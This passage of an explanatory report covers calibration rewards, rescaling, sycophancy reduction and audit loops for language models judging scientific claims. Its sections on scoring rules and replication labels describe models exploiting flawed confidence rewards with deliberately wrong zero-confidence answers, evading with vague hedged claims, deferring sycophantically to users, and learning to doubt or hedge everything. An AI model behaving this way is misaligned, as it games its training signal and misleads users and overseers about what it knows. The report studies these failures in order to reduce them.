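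The skill carried over only partly to new subjects. On AI tasks outside language processing, the best trained version scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%, so most of the trained version's advantage was gone. Forecasting whether a finding about minimum wages will hold up is a much bigger change of subject than moving from language processing to other AI tasks.

### A reward for honest probabilities

A reward based on the Brier score fixes the incentive. Let p be the chance that a claim holds up, given what the model knows, and let q be the probability it states. The reward is 1 − (q − outcome)², with the outcome coded 1 or 0 as before. On average the model earns:

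expected reward = p × (1 − (1 − q)²) + (1 − p) × (1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the model's answer, q, and it is zero when q equals p. For a claim with a 30% chance of being true, the average reward is 0.79 for an answer of 30%, 0.75 for 50%, 0.70 for 0% and 0.30 for 100%. Without the squaring, the reward would be 1 minus the absolute difference between q and the outcome. An answer of 30% would then average 0.58 and an answer of 0% would average 0.70, so the model would learn to exaggerate.

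Training can produce the same incentive when a model only gives verdicts. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes subtracting from each reward the probability the model had given to its chosen answer. If the claim again has a 60% chance of being sound, a model that says "sound" 90% of the time earns an average of 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 when it says "sound" and 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3 when it says "unsound", so training shifts it towards "unsound". Once it says "sound" 60% of the time, both answers earn zero on average and the shift stops.

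Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, used the Brier reward to train a model on biology. They built 96,000 hypotheses, for example that a certain drug makes a certain gene less active in one type of cancer cell. For each hypothesis, they gave the model up to 16 related results and had it estimate the probability that a direct test had supported the hypothesis. Half of the hypotheses were supported, so the Brier score to beat was 0.25.

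Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74, but their Brier scores were not statistically significantly better than 0.25. Their probabilities were generally too low. After training, Qwen3 30B, a much smaller open model, beat 0.25 in all three areas of biology. The best version reached a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUC of 0.82. It used a related scoring rule and output a number directly instead of writing it. The two versions trained with the Brier reward were the best calibrated, and reasoning before answering gave no advantage.

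Igoe and colleagues also measured how far each new result changed a model's estimate. Before training, when Qwen3 answered without reasoning, its updates were about eight times larger than the outcomes justified. The Brier reward brought them close to the right size. The version with the best Brier score made updates that were still more than twice as large as they should have been, so a good average score doesn't guarantee that a model gives a new study the right weight. That matters for contrarian claims, which often rest on one recent study.

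When a model has to give both an answer and its confidence, the reward has to cover both. Damani and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being correct and the model states that chance honestly, it earns p² on average, or 0.64 at 80% and 0.04 at 20%. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its confidence honestly. In their tests on a range of question-answering tasks, calibration improved substantially and accuracy stayed high, even on kinds of questions not used in training.

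Other scoring rules can reward cheating. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. The deliberately wrong answer scores higher whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows on practical datasets that models exploit flawed confidence rewards.

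A model can't use this trick when it must give a probability for someone else's claim. But a chatbot that chooses its own wording can do something similar. Instead of judging whether abortion explains half of the fall in crime, it can say with 99% confidence that some studies have found a link. To avoid rewarding this evasion, trainers would have to specify the claim in advance.

Newer methods train the model to give more than one number. *RL-ARC* (2026), for instance, also has the model state its confidence in its reasoning. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, a calibration reward gives a model the right incentive but doesn't guarantee that it will be well calibrated, so developers still have to check its probabilities on cases it hasn't seen.

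### Rescaling the probabilities afterwards

A cheaper remedy leaves the model alone and corrects its numbers. In the standard version, called Platt scaling, researchers collect forecasts with known outcomes and find the values of a and b that make this formula fit best:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

With a = 0 and b = 0.5, a forecast of 90% becomes 75% and one of 99% becomes 91%, which helps an overconfident model. A model whose forecasts are generally too low needs a positive a. For example, with a = 1.1 and b = 1, 25% becomes 50%.

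In Igoe and colleagues' biology tests, rescaling made untrained models nearly as well calibrated as the trained ones. It could not improve their ranking of the hypotheses, because the formula raises or lowers forecasts without changing their order. If a model gives the wine claim 60% and a sound contrarian claim 30%, the wine claim will still rank higher after rescaling. Telling the models to start from 50% was even easier because it needed no fitted formula, but it improved calibration only modestly and made the ranking worse.

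Rescaling also depends on the share of sound claims in the data. Suppose researchers fit the formula on a set of claims, half of them sound, then apply it to claims from popular books, where only a fifth are sound. A claim that the formula gives a 70% chance of being sound would then have only a 37% chance, because the starting odds are 1 to 4 instead of 1 to 1, which lowers the claim's odds from 2.33 to 0.58. The replication competition's third round had a milder form of this problem.

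To see how well training transfers, Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on the third. Calibration carried over, but the ability to rank true hypotheses above false ones did not. The calibration may have carried over only because exactly half of the hypotheses in every area were true. A model trained on biology might therefore give more sensible probabilities about social science, but it would still need to learn which social science claims should get higher probabilities.

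### Reducing deference to the user

Developers can reduce sycophancy by training models on artificial examples. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Google's PaLM models, which had agreed with false sums when a user endorsed them, even though they could otherwise identify the sums as false. After the training, the models no longer followed the user's mistake. The method worked best when the researchers first removed examples whose claims the model couldn't already identify as true or false. This limits its use for causal claims, because models often can't yet do so for the disputed ones.

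Prompts are easier to change than training. Bhalla and Gligorić tried the obvious instruction, telling the model not to be sycophantic, on debate questions. It helped some models only partly and made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. They had more success giving the model ten worked examples of a five-step routine. The model states what the user's remark suggests, what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite, what general knowledge supports, and what it would say if it ignored the user. Then it gives its final answer.

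When users expressed the most certainty, Claude Opus 4.6 was about 25 times as likely to say yes when pushed towards yes as when pushed towards no. With the examples, it was almost equally likely to say yes either way, and most of the other models also came close to this. The same examples usually helped on moral questions and on choices between two answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence the researchers supplied.

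Claude Haiku 4.5, however, already leaned slightly away from users' views, and the routine made this worse. Before the routine, it was on average about 0.9 times as likely to say yes when pushed towards yes as when pushed towards no. Afterwards, the ratio was about 0.6. Some of the debate questions are about social science, but they have no agreed answers, so the experiment shows that models became less dependent on the user's opinion without showing that their verdicts became more accurate.

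The UK AI Security Institute tested changing the user's message instead. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and turned each into statements of varying certainty. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave almost no sycophantic replies to the questions but many to the statements, especially when the user sounded convinced.

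They then had models turn statements back into questions before answering. "I'm convinced that thank-you notes keep staff healthy" would become "Do thank-you notes keep staff healthy?" This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. It worked best when one model rewrote the message and a second answered after seeing only the question, whereas a single model doing both had still read the original statement.

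GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote some of the replies and also graded them. They graded for flattery and excessive agreement, not truth, so a vague reply could have scored well. Rewriting the question can also remove evidence along with opinion. If the user mentions that the chain chose its shops at random, the rewritten question has to include that fact.

### Checking that the verdict follows from the reasoning

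A model that names a flaw and accepts the claim anyway needs a different remedy. Chang proposes one called Recursive Causal Audit, which works as follows:

1. The model gives a verdict and a short justification.
2. A Judge, which is a separate call to a language model, checks the answer without knowing the correct one. All the required parts must be present, they must not contradict each other, and the verdict must follow from the reasoning. If the user has pushed an opinion, the model must not simply have adopted it.
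3. If the answer fails, the model tries again with the Judge's criticism in front of it and instructions to be highly sceptical and ignore the user's hints.
4. After further failures, the model has to write out more of its argument, including the cause, the outcome, possible confounders and its assumptions. Eventually it must also state what evidence would change its verdict.
5. The process ends when an answer passes. If the retries run out, after a maximum of five, it returns the attempt with the least serious criticism.

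Chang reports that on CausalT3's counterfactual questions, models accepted more valid claims, rejected more invalid ones and answered "conditional" less often. He shows these changes only in a chart and doesn't test which part of the process produced them. Giving fewer "conditional" answers may not be an improvement, since many of those GPT-5.2 gave appear to have been correct.

The detailed results come from 500 maths word problems with hints. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, GPT-5.1 adopted 11.4% of the wrong hints. With the audit it adopted none, and its accuracy rose from 84% to 90.5%. But it also rejected 12% of the correct hints, all of which it had accepted before. GPT-3.5 did worse on the same problems, adopting between 24% and 32% of the wrong hints even with a Judge, depending on which model was the Judge.

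On these problems, the audit used about 18% more text than step-by-step prompting for GPT-5.1, but about six times as much for GPT-3.5. The frontier models averaged 1.8 retries per case, and GPT-3.5 averaged 3.4. Each retry took two model calls.

A consistent mistake passes every check. A model might output that the notes are the cause, sick leave is the outcome, nothing else changed, the 20 shops would otherwise have stayed at 14 days, and the claim is therefore valid. The verdict follows from the reasoning, so the Judge accepts it. The process still has some value because the assumption about the 14 days is written out, and a reader who knows that the chain picked its worst shops can see that it is wrong.

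### What could go wrong with replication labels

The obvious training data for judging social science claims are replication results, but there are very few of them. SCORE tested 274 claims, while Mule and colleagues trained on more than 10,000 pairs of ideas. A model trained on only a few hundred cases can easily learn coincidences. The artificial replication market used 41 features of each paper. If all of them were unrelated to replication, about two would still appear to predict it at the usual 5% threshold. A language model can pick up far more than 41 features, so more of them would appear predictive by chance.

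The labels are also noisy. Suppose half of the claims are true, 65% of true claims replicate, and 5% of false claims replicate by luck. If the labels recorded whether each claim was true, a model that perfectly separated true claims from false ones would improve its Brier score by 0.25 over a constant forecast. With replication labels it would improve by only 0.09, so training provides a much weaker signal for learning the difference.

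Such a model would also learn to predict replication instead of truth. Its best forecast for a claim it knew to be true would be 65%. In this example, a forecast can be converted back:

chance of being true = (chance of replicating − 0.05) / 0.60

So a claim with a 35% chance of replicating would have a 50% chance of being true. Because real replications differ in size and quality, no single formula would work for all of them.

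A model could also learn the style of weak papers. Papers that failed to replicate tend to be vaguer, more positive and more like a classic story. Popular accounts of sound research tend to share these traits, so a model trained to use them as cues might reject a true finding because of how a journalist retold it.

Mule and colleagues found similar shortcuts. One of their reward-trained models was right 79% of the time when the better idea had the longer description, but only 66% when it had the shorter one. Long and short descriptions had won almost equally often in the training data, so balanced data didn't prevent this bias. The model trained directly on outcomes showed no clear length bias, but it was right more often when the newer idea won (85%) than when the older one did (70%). Mule and colleagues consider this reasonable because newer methods are usually better. The same argument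 would justify marking down every surprising claim, since surprising findings replicate less often.

Training a model to be less credulous can easily make it doubt everything. If 90% of the training claims are unsound, a model that gives every claim a 10% chance of being sound gets a Brier score of 0.09, only 0.09 worse than perfect judgement. If the training penalises a model only for agreeing with users who are wrong, the model can avoid every penalty by disagreeing with everyone. Bhalla and Gligorić warn that models trained to do well on their measure might learn to always disagree or hedge.

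Developers can reduce these risks by using training data in which surprising claims are sound as often as expected ones, and users are right as often as they are wrong. They would then have to adjust the model's probabilities to match the real share of sound claims. Balanced data can also correct excessive doubt. In the biology experiments, where half of the hypotheses were true, training raised probabilities that had been too low.

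Invented studies could make up for the shortage of labels. Researchers could train a model mainly on pairs like the two supermarket stories, which differ only in how the chain chose its shops, and keep most of the replication results for rescaling its forecasts and for a final test. No published study appears to have tried this on social science claims. The nearest evidence is the replication competition, where training on earlier SCORE results seemed to help with other SCORE claims but not with claims from a different project.
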